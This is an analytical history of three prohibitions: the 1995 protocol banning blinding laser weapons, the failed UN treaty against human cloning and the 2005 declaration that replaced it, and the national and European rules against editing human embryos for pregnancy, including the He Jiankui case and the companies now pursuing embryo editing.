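The ICRC searched military journals for evidence that anyone was building blinding lasers, and found some. It then held four meetings of experts between 1989 and 1991. Engineers and eye specialists worked out what the lasers would do. Surgeons and psychiatrists compared blindness with other war injuries, because opponents of a ban kept arguing that it was better to be blinded than killed. At the last meeting, 37 officials from 22 countries disagreed on whether existing law already prohibited blinding, but most of them favoured a new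 protocol.

The campaigners had two good answers to the argument that blinding soldiers was better than killing them. Peters notes that rifles and similar weapons kill only about a quarter of the people they wound, and that about half of all wounded soldiers return to duty within fifty days, while a blinded soldier never does. Human Rights Watch added that an army would probably shoot the soldiers it had just blinded, so the laser would make killing easier instead of replacing it.

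The campaign lacked a forum for negotiations. It got one almost by accident in 1993, when France requested the first review conference of the CCW. Governments wanted the conference to deal with landmines, and they left room for a new protocol only after persistent pressure from Sweden.

In September 1994 the ICRC published an eight-page pamphlet, *Blinding Weapons: Gas 1918...Lasers 1990s?* Its cover showed soldiers blinded by gas in the First World War, a harm many people knew about at a time when hardly anyone had seen a laser injury. The World Medical Association, veterans' groups and organisations for the blind joined the campaign. By January 1995 the chairman of the preparatory talks had a draft protocol, and 25 countries had spoken in favour of one. The United States was the only country at the talks that opposed any protocol.

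### The Pentagon changes its mind

American Army lawyers had concluded in 1988 that blinding an enemy soldier with a laser was lawful. In February 1995 President Clinton opposed a ban for a different reason, telling members of Congress that it would divert attention from landmines. Peters finds this unconvincing because the legislators Clinton wrote to were leaders of the campaign against landmines.

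Human Rights Watch published a report in May that described ten American laser weapon programmes, many previously unknown to the public. The report also cited an Army legal review, obtained under the Freedom of Information Act, on what the LCMS could do to a retina. Doswald-Beck credits this report, the press coverage and further work by the ICRC with prompting a high-level review at the Pentagon. On 31 July, 51 members of Congress wrote to Defense Secretary William Perry asking for a policy against deliberate blinding.

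Some officers also had doubts. Arkin reports that when the military sent experimental lasers to Somalia in January 1995, the commander there, Lieutenant General Anthony Zinni, forbade troops to dazzle or flash-blind people with them.

The Army nevertheless awarded a production contract for the LCMS on 31 August. Human Rights Watch values the contract at $16.8 million for 50 weapons and 25 training units, and Arkin at $12 million for 20 weapons. The next day Perry announced that the Pentagon prohibited lasers specifically designed to cause permanent blindness and would support negotiations to ban them. Human Rights Watch welcomed the change but suspected that Perry had worded it to protect the LCMS, which the Army classed as a weapon against optics. On 5 October, with the talks in Vienna almost finished, the deputy defence secretary cancelled the LCMS as well.

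### The Vienna conference

The review conference opened on 25 September. The German ambassador Wolfgang Hoffmann, who chaired the talks on lasers, limited them to four half-day sessions so that they would not hold up the talks on landmines. Nobody knew whether China would support a ban, but at the first session its delegate said China was ready to negotiate.

Britain and the United States worried that soldiers who accidentally blinded someone with a rangefinder might face war crimes charges. Germany replied that the victims mattered more than the possible defendants. On the evening of 3 October, a few of the states most concerned worked out a compromise and presented it to the rest as the only one possible. Ten states also wanted to ban production, but four refused, arguing that a ban on production would require verification, which the protocol lacks. Austria had more success with its proposal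 to ban transfers, arguing that a party might otherwise supply the weapon to a state outside the protocol.

The conference adopted Protocol IV on 13 October. The landmine negotiations had broken down, and SIPRI records that the conference completed only one of its two main tasks.

### Moral revulsion or a low price?

Supporters of the ban tend to attribute it to moral revulsion, which many delegates expressed. France said that blinding as a method of warfare was a perversion. Switzerland told the conference that humanitarian motives should prevail over all military considerations, according to Human Rights Watch.

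But people had been making the moral case for twenty years with little effect. Doswald-Beck recalls that many officials readily accepted a duty to protect civilians but struggled with the idea of limiting the harm an army may do to enemy soldiers in battle. Britain and the United States also rejected every text they thought might restrict their rangefinders, however strongly other delegates felt about blindness.

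Sceptics think states agreed to the ban because they were giving up little. A laser needs a clear line of sight, and smoke or dust weakens the beam. The operator cannot easily tell whether the beam hit, or by how much it missed. After interviewing people in the American programmes, Human Rights Watch concluded that the weapons had very little military value. Watts similarly writes that the weapons did not seem to reach any target that others could not. Jan Lodal, a senior Pentagon official, said that blinding made many people uncomfortable and that there were "no ascertainable military requirements" for it.

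This evidence is weaker than it looks. Human Rights Watch was campaigning for a ban and had reason to play down the weapon's value. Lodal was defending a decision that the Pentagon had already made. Other parts of the military wanted these lasers. The Marine Corps ranked a laser weapon fourteenth among the 29 types of equipment it most needed for close combat, and the Army planned to buy 2,500 laser weapons, so it presumably considered them useful.

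A better-supported explanation is that the ban left other lasers alone. Of the 13 countries that spoke about lasers at a preparatory meeting in 1994, 12 approved of a ban, but many insisted that it must not affect rangefinding or targeting. Michael Matheson, who led the American delegation in Vienna, said at a 2022 UNODA webinar that the protocol's narrow scope had helped win over reluctant states. However, the narrow scope does not explain why any state wanted a ban in the first place.

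The fate of the LCMS is the best test of the two explanations. In 1994 Army lawyers had argued that the weapon would remain legal under a ban on lasers intended solely to blind, because its main purpose was to disrupt optics. The final protocol also makes an exception for blinding as a side effect of lasers used against optical equipment. If the United States had cared only about giving up as little as possible, it could have signed the protocol and tried to keep the LCMS. Instead it cancelled the weapon on the day that delegates finished the text. Norinco also seems to have withdrawn the ZM-87 from sale, according to Doswald-Beck. Crootof's argument that states gave up very little therefore describes the treaty's text better than it describes what these two countries initially did.

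The Pentagon also had a selfish motive, because it did not want to face these weapons. Its spokesman explained the cancellation partly as a chance to stop a dangerous new weapon from spreading. Experts at the ICRC's 1991 meeting had estimated that rich countries would have such lasers to themselves for 20 or 30 years at most. The ICRC later told delegates that one would cost no more than an ordinary rifle, though given the price of the LCMS, this was a forecast at best. American forces had a lot to lose because they relied heavily on binoculars, sights and rangefinders, and the Marine Corps feared that enemy lasers would make it dangerous to look through them.

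The ban probably had to require governments to give up little, since the conference worked by consensus and the United States and Britain would have blocked a wider ban. But that was not enough to secure a ban, because governments leave plenty of marginal weapons unregulated. Without the campaign, the US Army would probably have gone on buying its laser weapon.

### Was 1995 the right moment?

Renic uses this case to argue that a ban is easiest to win when a weapon is about to become viable. His ICRC blog post, *Autonomous Weapons Systems*, starts from a dilemma that David Collingridge described in 1980. A new technology is easy to control while nobody knows what harm it will do, but by the time people know, control is slow and expensive. Renic thinks there is a short period between these stages when a battle-ready weapon seems imminent. Governments can no longer dismiss it as fantasy, but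 no army depends on it yet.

Doswald-Beck's history gives this some support. She writes that the news about the ZM-87 and the LCMS helped campaigners, although it seemed somewhat discouraging, because it removed "a certain indifference" in ministries that had thought such weapons were far off. At the 2022 webinar she again said that momentum grew as industry came closer to mass production.

The order of events fits Renic's account less well. In January 1995, 25 countries had already backed a protocol, before the ZM-87 was on sale and months before Norinco showed it that spring. The ICRC's meetings and pamphlet had won most of that support. The news in 1995 seems to have mattered mainly to the remaining doubters, and even in Washington, pressure from Congress and Human Rights Watch also played a part.

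Waiting was also risky. By August 1995 the Army had signed a contract for the LCMS, and the manufacturer expected many more orders. If the review conference had met two or three years later, the weapon might have been in service, with officers and members of Congress ready to defend it. The date of the conference had nothing to do with lasers, so the campaigners were lucky with the timing. Campaigners who deliberately wait for a weapon to become viable cannot count on a conference being held at the right time.

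### The record since 1998

Protocol IV took effect on 30 July 1998. In a statement reproduced in the Acronym Institute's *Blinding Lasers Ban Enters Into Force* (1998), the ICRC called it the first ban since 1868 to outlaw a weapon before it was used in battle. China joined that November, but the United States joined only in 2009. The United Nations treaty record, *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons*, lists 109 parties. Watts counted 104 in July 2015, when the states that had not joined included Egypt, Indonesia, both Koreas and Iran, which had spoken in favour of a ban in 1994.

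No army is confirmed to have used a dedicated blinding laser in battle since the ban. The closest known incident happened in March 2003, when lasers from the North Korean side of the border illuminated two American Apache helicopters without hurting the crews. American officials suspected a ZM-87. North Korea was not a party to the protocol. If the officials were right, at least one of these Norinco weapons had reached a foreign army, though possibly before China joined the protocol.

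People have continued to aim other lasers at aircrews and sailors. In 1997 a Canadian helicopter pilot and an American naval officer suffered eye injuries while photographing a Russian merchant ship off the Pacific coast, but investigators could not prove that the ship had fired a laser. In 2018 the United States accused Chinese personnel at a base in Djibouti of injuring two American airmen with lasers. Australia in 2022 and Germany in 2025 made similar complaints about Chinese warships, though neither reported lasting injuries. China denied the American and German accusations and disputed Australia's account.

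In February 2023 a Chinese coast guard vessel shone a green laser at a Philippine Coast Guard ship, whose crew reported temporary blindness. China said its crew had used a hand-held speed detector and a laser pointer. A columnist for VERA Files, a Philippine news organisation, argued that China had broken Protocol IV, which both countries have joined. The argument is weak, because the protocol bans weapons designed to blind permanently and the states that negotiated it had armed conflict in mind. Most similar laser incidents fall outside the ban for the same reasons, although they can be very dangerous to pilots.

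Armies have adopted dazzlers, which are lasers meant to overwhelm a person's vision briefly. American troops in Iraq began using them in 2006 to warn drivers who did not stop at checkpoints. The US Navy has since fitted dazzlers to destroyers to confuse the cameras on drones. Whether a laser dazzles or blinds depends partly on distance. Doswald-Beck warned in 1996 that any laser that blinds people temporarily at one range will blind them permanently at a shorter one. The protocol requires its parties to take feasible precautions against permanent blindness, but sets no limit on a dazzler's power.

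Governments have shown little interest in tightening the rules. At the 2022 webinar, Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch suggested that they had avoided discussing how well the protocol works because they feared reopening it. Peter Herby, a disarmament consultant, thought a review conference could deal with dazzling without reopening the protocol.

The most powerful military lasers burn through the body of a drone or rocket, or heat it until it fails. China displayed a large naval laser, the LY-1, at a parade in Beijing in September 2025. Israel's military received its first operational Iron Beam, a laser for shooting down rockets and drones, that December. The protocol does not prohibit either weapon, since neither is designed to blind people. But their beams can reflect off a target and injure the eyes of pilots or people on the ground. The protocol excuses blinding of this kind as a side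 effect, so long as the state using the laser has taken feasible precautions.

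## Why did the UN fail to agree a treaty against human cloning?

When the United Nations took up human cloning in 2001, almost every government opposed the birth of cloned babies, but the countries that wanted a broader ban would not accept a treaty that covered only that. After more than three years of talks, the General Assembly adopted a declaration with no legal force. In the 1995 Vienna talks on blinding lasers, by contrast, the ten states that wanted to ban production settled for less when four others refused.

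### One technique, two uses

To clone a mammal, a scientist removes the nucleus from an egg and replaces it with the nucleus of a body cell from the animal to be copied. If the egg divides normally, it becomes a blastocyst, a hollow ball of cells ready to implant in a womb. *Negotiating the UN Declaration on Human Cloning* (Arsanjani 2006) cites a statement by the world's science academies that distinguishes two uses of the blastocyst. In reproductive cloning, someone places it in a womb and a baby is born. In cloning for research, often called therapeutic cloning, scientists break it up to grow stem cells, which can turn into many kinds of tissue.

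A lawyer can easily distinguish reproductive cloning from research cloning, since only reproductive cloning involves a pregnancy. But someone who regards an embryo as a human life will also object to research cloning, because it creates embryos in order to destroy them.

Human cloning became an urgent issue in February 1997, when the Roslin Institute in Scotland announced the birth of Dolly, a sheep cloned from an adult's cell. Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 reconstructed eggs, but several people still promised to clone humans. The best known was Severino Antinori, an Italian embryologist who had helped a 63-year-old woman give birth in 1994. Clonaid, a company linked to a religious movement called the Raëlians, announced in December 2002 that it had produced a cloned girl, but it never showed anyone the child or a DNA test.

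### How the agreement came apart

In 2001 France and Germany asked the General Assembly for a treaty against reproductive cloning alone. On 12 December the Assembly set up a committee, open to all members, to consider one. The agreement was weaker than it looked. Arsanjani, who worked in the UN's legal office, lists ten countries that sponsored the resolution but later opposed its approach, including Italy, Spain, Portugal and Nigeria.

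By the autumn of 2002 two camps had rival drafts, and the Assembly postponed choosing between them for a year. In April 2003 Costa Rica submitted a complete draft treaty against all human cloning. Forty-five states, including the United States, then sponsored a resolution for a total ban, according to the chronology in the United Nations' *Ad Hoc Committee on an International Convention against the Reproductive Cloning*. Fourteen, including Belgium, Britain, China and Japan, sponsored a narrower one. UN News' *General Assembly legal committee postpones cloning debate for two years* (2003) reports that both texts would have banned all reproductive cloning and differed only on other uses of human cells.

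Supporters of the total ban said that research cloning treated human life as raw material and that laboratories would exploit women to obtain eggs. Britain replied that its national stem cell bank would share cells among researchers, so they would need few new embryos. Supporters of research cloning also argued that embryonic cells can produce far more kinds of tissue than adult ones, and that human rights treaties protect scientific freedom. Supporters of the total ban countered that if laboratories were full of cloned embryos, inspectors could not rule out someone implanting one.

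On 6 November 2003 Iran, acting for the Organization of the Islamic Conference, moved to postpone the debate for two years. The Assembly's legal committee agreed by 80 votes to 79, with 15 abstentions. CBS News' *U.N. Shelves Cloning Ban* called the result a blow to the American campaign because it stopped the committee from voting on either resolution.

All 14 sponsors of the narrow ban voted for the postponement, although it shelved their own text. Of the 45 sponsors of the total ban, 43 voted against the postponement. The other two, Benin and Côte d'Ivoire, do not appear in the voting record. If they had voted with their co-sponsors, the motion would have failed.

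The United States and Costa Rica then tried to get the full Assembly to overturn the decision. According to Aschwanden's *UN to vote on cloning in one year, not two*, they apparently found that they lacked the votes for their treaty and proposed a one-year delay instead. The Assembly accepted the delay without a vote on 9 December.

States were still divided after another year. In 2004, more than sixty sponsored the total ban and more than twenty sponsored the narrow one. In October the American delegate, Susan Moore, told the committee that a ban on reproductive cloning alone was "unacceptable to the United States and many other countries", The Scientist reported. In November the committee gave up on a treaty and decided to draft a declaration.

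### What the declaration asks for

The legal committee approved the text on 18 February 2005 by 71 votes to 35, with 43 abstentions. The General Assembly adopted it on 8 March by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions (UN General Assembly, *United Nations Declaration on Human Cloning*, 2005). Fewer than half of the UN's 191 members voted in favour, though seven more governments said afterwards that they had meant to. Of the two countries that had started the process, France voted against the declaration and Germany voted for it.

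The declaration calls on states to outlaw human cloning in all its forms "inasmuch as they are incompatible with human dignity" and with protecting human life. "Inasmuch as" can mean "because", in which case the declaration condemns all cloning, or "to the extent that", in which case each government may decide which forms are incompatible with dignity and permit the rest. Britain and other countries that allowed research cloning said the declaration would make no difference to their work, according to the Progress Educational Trust, a British charity concerned with genetics and fertility.

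The declaration also has no separate clause on reproductive cloning, the one practice nearly everyone wanted to stop. A government that rejects the broad prohibition therefore has no narrower one to accept.

### Why a shared aim produced no treaty

Both camps wanted to outlaw cloned babies, but each also feared something more than it wanted that treaty. The United States and its allies would have liked a total ban best, and Moore's statement shows that they preferred no treaty to a narrow one. Britain, Belgium and China wanted the narrow ban, and their votes in November 2003 suggest that they preferred no treaty to a total one. Having no treaty was each side's second choice, so that is what they got. (Some of the 14 may have only wanted time. Arsanjani mentions that a delay left room for a new American administration with a different policy.)

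The total-ban camp's refusal to accept half of what it wanted is harder to explain, since the states that hoped to stop the production of blinding lasers had accepted a ban on their use and transfer. The difference is probably that a treaty singling out reproductive cloning would have suggested that research cloning was acceptable, whereas banning the use of a laser does not make manufacturing one more respectable. A country that allowed cloned embryos but forbade anyone to implant them would also, in practice, have required their destruction. Governments that considered this killing saw the narrow treaty as worse than no treaty. They would also have lost their leverage by agreeing to it, since the ban on cloned babies was all they had to offer in exchange for the wider one.

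The leverage was weak because Britain could outlaw reproductive cloning at home without a treaty, and had done so in 2001. A majority also could not have imposed a ban on the other states, because a treaty binds only the states that join it. If the Assembly had adopted Costa Rica's draft, the countries with active research programmes would presumably not have joined.

Arsanjani puts more weight on religion, and warns of the impasses that follow when international negotiations "lose a secular tone". American politics also mattered. Congress was stuck on the same question, and The New Atlantis remarked that anyone who had watched the congressional debate would have found the UN's deadlock familiar. Religion and American politics explain why some governments insisted on tying the two bans together. They do not by themselves explain the failure, since those governments could have kept their religious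 objections to research cloning and still signed a treaty that left it out.

The Council of Europe's 1998 protocol on cloning bans any attempt to create a human being genetically identical to another, but leaves each country to define "human being". The Netherlands, for instance, declared on signing that it took the term to mean only people who had been born. Delegates at the UN later suggested similar wording, but the supporters of a total ban rejected it.

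The two sides were fighting over research that did not yet exist. In 2004 a South Korean team led by Hwang Woo-suk reported stem cells from a cloned human embryo, which made American scientists afraid of falling behind. Hwang's results were fraudulent, and nobody obtained such cells until 2013. By then researchers had learned to return ordinary adult cells to an embryo-like state without using an egg or an embryo, and most laboratories that want stem cells matched to a patient now use this method. In July 2026 the longevity entrepreneur Bryan Johnson announced that he had cloned himself, but *Bryan Johnson Says He’s Cloned Himself “As a Newborn”* (Landymore, 2026) explains that he had in fact made stem cells of this kind. Governments agreed on banning reproductive cloning, but they lost the treaty because of a dispute over a technique that soon mattered much less.

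### The rules that do exist

The European protocol, which took effect in 2001 and has about two dozen parties, is the only binding international ban specifically on human cloning. It defines "genetically identical" as sharing the same nuclear gene set. A clone also gets a small amount of DNA from the egg, outside the nucleus, so without this definition someone could argue that it is not an exact copy. Britain and Germany have never joined the protocol's parent convention on biomedicine, so the protocol does not bind them.

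UNESCO, the UN's agency for science and culture, acted even earlier. Article 11 of its declaration on the human genome, adopted in November 1997, says that practices contrary to human dignity, "such as reproductive cloning of human beings, shall not be permitted". The declaration is not binding, but it rejects reproductive cloning more clearly than the 2005 declaration does. If there is a global norm against cloned babies, as campaigners for AI red lines believe, UNESCO stated it more than seven years before the 2005 vote they cite.

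Dozens of countries ban reproductive cloning under national law. France classes it as a crime against the human species, punishable by up to 30 years in prison, and in 2021 China made it a crime to implant a cloned human embryo in a person or an animal. The United States has no federal ban, but several states, including California, have their own.

UNESCO's bioethics committee reopened the question in 2008. It thought the non-binding texts were inadequate, but governments were still divided over research cloning and no negotiations followed. The committee again recommended a binding treaty against reproductive cloning in 2015, also without result.

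### Why there are no known human clones

Nobody has shown that a cloned human being has ever been born. The 2005 declaration had little to do with this, since the countries that voted against it mostly had their own bans and the others were free to ignore it. National laws are a more plausible explanation, but another is that cloning works very badly in primates.

In January 2018 a team at the Institute of Neuroscience in Shanghai reported the first monkeys cloned by the method used to clone Dolly the sheep. Using cells from a fetus, the team put 79 embryos into 21 surrogate mothers and got two healthy babies. Using cells from an adult, it put 181 embryos into 42 surrogates. Twenty-two became pregnant and two gave birth, but both infants soon died. The experiment with adult cells is closer to what a person who wanted a clone would ask for.

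*Cloning of a gene-edited macaque monkey by somatic cell nuclear transfer* (2019) described a larger, more successful attempt with cells from a living monkey. The researchers transferred 325 embryos to 65 surrogates and found 16 pregnancies, which led to five births, only one for every 13 surrogates.

Cloned monkey embryos often fail because the placenta does not develop properly. Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Reprogramming mechanism dissection and trophoblast replacement application*, got around this by replacing a cloned embryo's trophoblast, the outer layer that forms the placenta, with one from an embryo made by ordinary fertilisation. They began with 113 cloned embryos, transferred 11 and obtained one rhesus monkey that survived for more than two years. Using this method in humans would use up a normally conceived embryo for every clone attempted. The early stages also remain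 difficult. In *Derivation of embryonic stem cells from cloned blastocysts* (2025), which aimed to make stem cells rather than babies, only 14.5 per cent of cloned marmoset embryos made from skin-type cells reached the blastocyst stage.

At these rates, a fertility clinic would have to put dozens of women through pregnancies that mostly failed, and a surviving child might well be ill. Infertile couples have much better options in IVF and donated eggs or sperm. Companies have sold cloned dogs for years, so there is demand for copies of a particular animal, but their customers do not have to carry the pregnancies.

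A few people said they tried anyway. Panayiotis Zavos, a fertility specialist who had once worked with Antinori, claimed in 2009 to have put 11 cloned embryos into four women, none of whom had a lasting pregnancy, but he offered no proof. If the claim was true, he failed for biological reasons, not legal ones, though the law may well have made it harder for him to find help. The people best able to clone a human work in universities and licensed clinics, where an attempt would end their careers and in many countries send them to prison. On the present evidence, there are no human clones mainly because of technical failure, but legal and professional sanctions are the reason so few competent people have worked on the problem.

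The law will matter more if the failure rate falls or somebody finds a new reason to want a clone. R3 Bio, a startup in Richmond, California, may have found one. In March 2026 the company said it had raised money to grow brainless monkey "organ sacks" as an alternative to animal testing. MIT Technology Review then reported that its founder, John Schloendorn, had also pitched brainless human clones as spare bodies. The company now says on its website that it works only with microscopic structures in cell culture and not with live primates. Improbable Research's *How to Not Say No, Corporately* (2026) points out that this statement does not deny the report.

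The existing bans might not cover a spare body of this kind, because most were written to prevent the birth of a child. California forbids implanting a cloned embryo to start a pregnancy that could result in the birth of a human being. R3 Bio could argue that a body without a brain is not a human being, and the European protocol lets each country decide what counts as one.

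## Have the prohibitions on editing human embryos held?

No worldwide treaty bans editing a human embryo and starting a pregnancy with it, and the UN has never voted on the matter as it did on cloning. A 1997 European treaty, which took effect in December 1999, bans the practice in the countries that have ratified it. Elsewhere, national laws and a series of appeals by scientists restrain it. In 2018 a researcher in China defied his country's rules and those appeals and produced the first edited babies. American companies are now openly preparing to attempt the practice once the law allows it.

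### Article 13 of the Oviedo Convention

The treaty is the Council of Europe's *Convention on Human Rights and Biomedicine* (1997), usually called the Oviedo Convention. Article 13 allows people to modify the human genome only to prevent, diagnose or treat disease, and never with the aim of introducing "any modification in the genome of any descendants". Doctors may therefore alter a patient's blood or liver cells, because the patient's children won't inherit those changes, but they may not alter an egg, sperm or embryo that will become a child.

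In 1997 nobody had a practical way to edit human embryos. The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* describes the drafters' "ultimate fear" as the deliberate production of people, or whole groups, with chosen characteristics. Article 18 also bans creating embryos for research, which limits laboratory work too. According to Vidalis (2022), in *Genome Editing in Human Gametes and Embryos*, this ban leaves researchers in member countries with only the embryos that couples made for fertility treatment and never used.

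The drafters made Article 13 hard to weaken. States may restrict some of the convention's other protections for the sake of public health or safety, but not this one. A state could have entered a reservation if its existing law conflicted with the article. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Convention on human rights and biomedicine* lists nine parties with reservations or declarations. None of these concerns Article 13, and most are about matters such as taking bone marrow from children.

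Thirty-one states have ratified the convention, most recently Armenia, where it took effect in February 2026. Six more, including Italy, the Netherlands and Sweden, signed it but never ratified it. Some countries outside Europe took part in the drafting and could have signed, but none did, so the convention binds neither China nor the United States.

Britain and Germany stayed out of the convention for opposite reasons. British law lets researchers create embryos, which Article 18 forbids. *Convention on Human Rights and Biomedicine*, a summary by the German bioethics centre DRZE, explains that critics in Germany, where memories of Nazi medical experiments shaped the debate, objected that the convention permits some research on people who cannot consent. When other countries signed the additional protocol on cloning in January 1998, the Associated Press' *European countries sign ban on human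 cloning* reported that Britain found that text too strict and Germany found it too mild. A British health minister gave Parliament a vaguer explanation, saying that domestic policy on several of the convention's subjects was still unresolved (Hansard, 2004).

The Center for Genetics and Society's *European Convention Continues to Ban Germline Editing* (2022) notes that both countries ban the creation of edited babies in their own law, though neither has joined the convention. Germany has punished the alteration of human reproductive cells with up to five years in prison since 1991.

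### Enforcement and the 2022 review

The convention has no inspectors, and no international court hears complaints about it. Each party must write the rules into national law, give its courts the power to stop a violation quickly, and provide penalties. A scientist who implants an edited embryo in Spain would therefore answer to a Spanish court. The Council of Europe's secretary general may ask a government to explain how its law implements the convention. The European Court of Human Rights may give advisory opinions on the convention's meaning, but in 2021 it turned down the first request for one, which concerned psychiatric patients. The treaty ordinarily has its effect through changes to national law. When Armenia ratified it, for example, the country began checking its legislation against the convention and preparing amendments, according to a Council of Europe summary.

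In November 2020 the convention's bioethics committee began to re-examine Article 13 because gene editing had advanced so much. It concluded in June 2021 that the conditions for changing the article "were not met". The Council of Europe's *Conclusions of the re-examination process of Article 13* (2022), which a successor committee adopted a year later, instead clarify that the article covers research as well as medical treatment, and that nobody may use edited eggs, sperm or embryos for procreation. Laboratory research on edited embryos is acceptable if an ethics or regulatory body approves it. Vidalis points out that this went beyond the original explanation, which had mentioned such research only on eggs and sperm. Research of this kind might one day make it safe to create edited children, which the article still prohibits.

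### The appeals of 2015

CRISPR, which scientists turned into an editing tool in 2012, prompted all this. A guide molecule leads an enzyme to a chosen stretch of DNA, and the enzyme cuts both strands. The cell then repairs the break, either imprecisely, which usually disables the gene, or by copying a correct version. CRISPR was cheap and simple enough for many laboratories to try editing an embryo.

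In March 2015, amid rumours that someone had already edited human embryos, two groups of scientists published appeals within days of each other. Edward Lanphier, who ran a gene-editing company, and four colleagues asked researchers to stop editing human embryos even in the laboratory. David Baltimore, Jennifer Doudna and others wanted to discourage only attempts to make babies from edited embryos. The broader request failed almost at once, because in April a team in Guangzhou reported editing embryos that could not have developed to birth. The narrower one had more support. *Human Germline Interventions* (Hildt, 2016) describes a broad consensus, at least in Western countries, for banning heritable changes.

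That December the American, British and Chinese academies held the first international summit on human gene editing. Its organising committee said it would be irresponsible to make edited babies until researchers had resolved the safety problems and there was "broad societal consensus" about the proposed use. The committee endorsed supervised laboratory research on embryos.

These conditions soon began to loosen. In 2017 the American academies suggested that heritable editing might one day be permissible for some serious diseases. They neither recommended going ahead nor called for a moratorium or ban, according to *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China*, a 2025 comparison of Chinese, American and British rules.

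### He Jiankui

In November 2018, just before the second summit, in Hong Kong, the biophysicist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls from embryos he had edited. His team in Shenzhen had recruited couples in which the man had HIV. The team used CRISPR to disable CCR5, a gene for a protein that most strains of HIV use to enter cells. Some people inherit broken copies of this gene and resist infection. A second woman was already pregnant with a third edited child, who was born in 2019.

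The medical case for the experiment was very weak. Clinics can already wash a father's sperm to keep him from passing on HIV, so the girls were not at risk of catching it from him at conception. He's own data showed that one twin still had a working copy of CCR5 and that neither had the natural mutation he was trying to imitate. The edits also seemed to differ from cell to cell.

In December 2019 a Shenzhen court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan. Two colleagues received lesser sentences. Chinese health ministry rules had forbidden implanting edited embryos since 2003 but carried no criminal penalty, so the court convicted him of practising medicine without a licence. It also found that the team had forged an ethics approval. In 2021 China made implanting an edited embryo a crime punishable by up to seven years in prison. He Jiankui was released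 in 2022. In January 2026 he said the three children were healthy, but no independent body has examined them.

He Jiankui's secrecy suggests that he knew how other scientists would react. Yet his application for ethics approval reportedly cited the American academies' 2017 report as support. Any norm written as a list of conditions has this weakness, because someone who wants to go ahead can decide for himself that he has met them. The norm also depended on people reporting breaches. Several American scientists had known of He's plans, and some had urged him to stop, but none of them disclosed the plans publicly.

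### Moratorium or pathway?

The organisers of the Hong Kong summit condemned He's experiment as irresponsible, but in the same statement they said it was time to define a "rigorous, responsible translational pathway" towards clinical trials, meaning a set of standards that would eventually let trials begin. Many critics thought this was the wrong conclusion to draw from the experiment.

In March 2019 Eric Lander, Emmanuelle Charpentier, Feng Zhang and 15 others, from seven countries in all, replied in the journal Nature with a call for a moratorium. They asked each government to promise not to permit any pregnancy with an edited embryo for a fixed period, perhaps five years. After that, a country could allow such pregnancies if it gave public notice, waited about two years for international discussion, and found broad agreement among its own people. The group explicitly opposed a permanent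 ban. The US National Institutes of Health backed the proposal.

Other prominent scientists objected. Baltimore, who had chaired the 2015 summit, said its organisers had deliberately avoided the word "moratorium" because people associate it with rigid rules, which he thought unwise in such a fast-changing field. Others feared that a moratorium would be hard to lift, or pointed out that it would not have stopped He. Chinese regulations did not stop him either, so this last point is a weak argument against a moratorium. A moratorium might have deterred the people who helped him, and it would have removed the ambiguity that he exploited. Governments never made the pledge, so its effect is unknown.

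A better test came in June 2019, when the Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov said that he wanted to implant edited embryos too, at first against HIV and later to prevent an inherited form of deafness. Russian law was unclear. The World Health Organization (WHO) had stated in March that it would be irresponsible for anyone to proceed, and in October the Russian health ministry cited the WHO's position and said that clinical use would be premature. Rebrikov has not announced a pregnancy. The WHO's statement had no legal force, but it seems to have helped a government refuse a scientist who was ready to act. However, Rebrikov had also said he would seek official permission, which He Jiankui did not do.

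The WHO's expert committee published a full framework in July 2021. It proposed a registry of gene-editing trials and a way for people to report dangerous or illegal work, and advised that any heritable editing take place only in countries with laws and oversight to govern it. *Heritable human genome editing*, a legal article, quotes the committee's statement that it "encourages but cannot mandate" a coordinated approach.

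By then some scientific bodies had moved closer to eventual approval. In 2020 a commission of the American academies and Britain's Royal Society described what the first acceptable uses might be, limiting them to severe single-gene diseases in couples with few or no alternatives. In 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research moved heritable editing from its category of prohibited research to a new one, "currently not permitted". In *Heritable genome editing in human beings*, a report to the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly, Schennach (2023) calls this push for a pathway to approval "shocking" and complains that the question is no longer whether to edit embryos but how.

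Schennach thinks the third summit, held in London in March 2023, went further in this direction, but its statement can be read as more cautious. The organisers listed conditions for going ahead, but said that none had been met and that public debate was unfinished. They also dropped the 2018 language saying it was time to define a pathway. He Jiankui's experiment probably made scientists more careful for a while.

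The latest appeal came in May 2025, when three organisations representing the gene therapy industry and its researchers called for a ten-year international moratorium on heritable editing. They were the International Society for Cell & Gene Therapy, the American Society of Gene & Cell Therapy and the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine. Their members treat patients by editing ordinary body cells, and a scandal over damaged babies could turn regulators and the public against that work too. This commercial interest makes the three organisations more reliable supporters of a pause than people who object on principle but have nothing to lose.

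### Companies and better tools

Other entrepreneurs see commercial potential in embryo editing. Preventive, a San Francisco company founded by the gene-editing scientist Lucas Harrington, launched publicly in October 2025 with about $30 million in funding. Its backers include Sam Altman, head of OpenAI, and Brian Armstrong, head of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. Harrington says the company wants to find out whether editing embryos can safely prevent disease, and will not proceed to pregnancies unless it can. The Wall Street Journal reported that Preventive had considered working in the United Arab Emirates because of American restrictions.

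Origin Genomics, in New York, has a similar aim. Stein (2026) reports in *Making gene-edited babies is illegal* that its founder, Cathy Tie, wants to show that the benefits of repairing disease-causing genes in embryos outweigh the risks, and that its laboratory is testing the technology on cells. Neither company has announced a pregnancy.

Their prospects depend on whether anyone can edit an embryo without damaging it. In 2020 Dieter Egli's team at Columbia University reported trying to correct a mutation in the gene EYS that can cause blindness. The researchers fertilised healthy eggs with sperm from a man who carried the mutation, and used CRISPR to cut the faulty copy. They hoped each embryo would repair the cut by copying the mother's healthy gene. Some did, but about half failed to repair it. Some embryos lost large pieces of DNA, and others lost the whole chromosome.

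Base editing avoids that kind of cut. It chemically changes a single letter of DNA and nicks only one strand, so the chromosome does not break in two. In 2025 doctors treated a baby with a life-threatening metabolic disease using a base editor made for that one patient. On 1 June 2026 Egli's team posted the results of using base editors in fertilised eggs and two-cell embryos. *Scientists Concerned Latest Gene Editing of Human Embryos Could "Open the Floodgates"* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that the team wanted to show that the method could change embryos without the harm CRISPR had caused. *Scientists edited DNA in human embryos* (Gefen, 2026) notes that the team did not intend any of the embryos for pregnancy.

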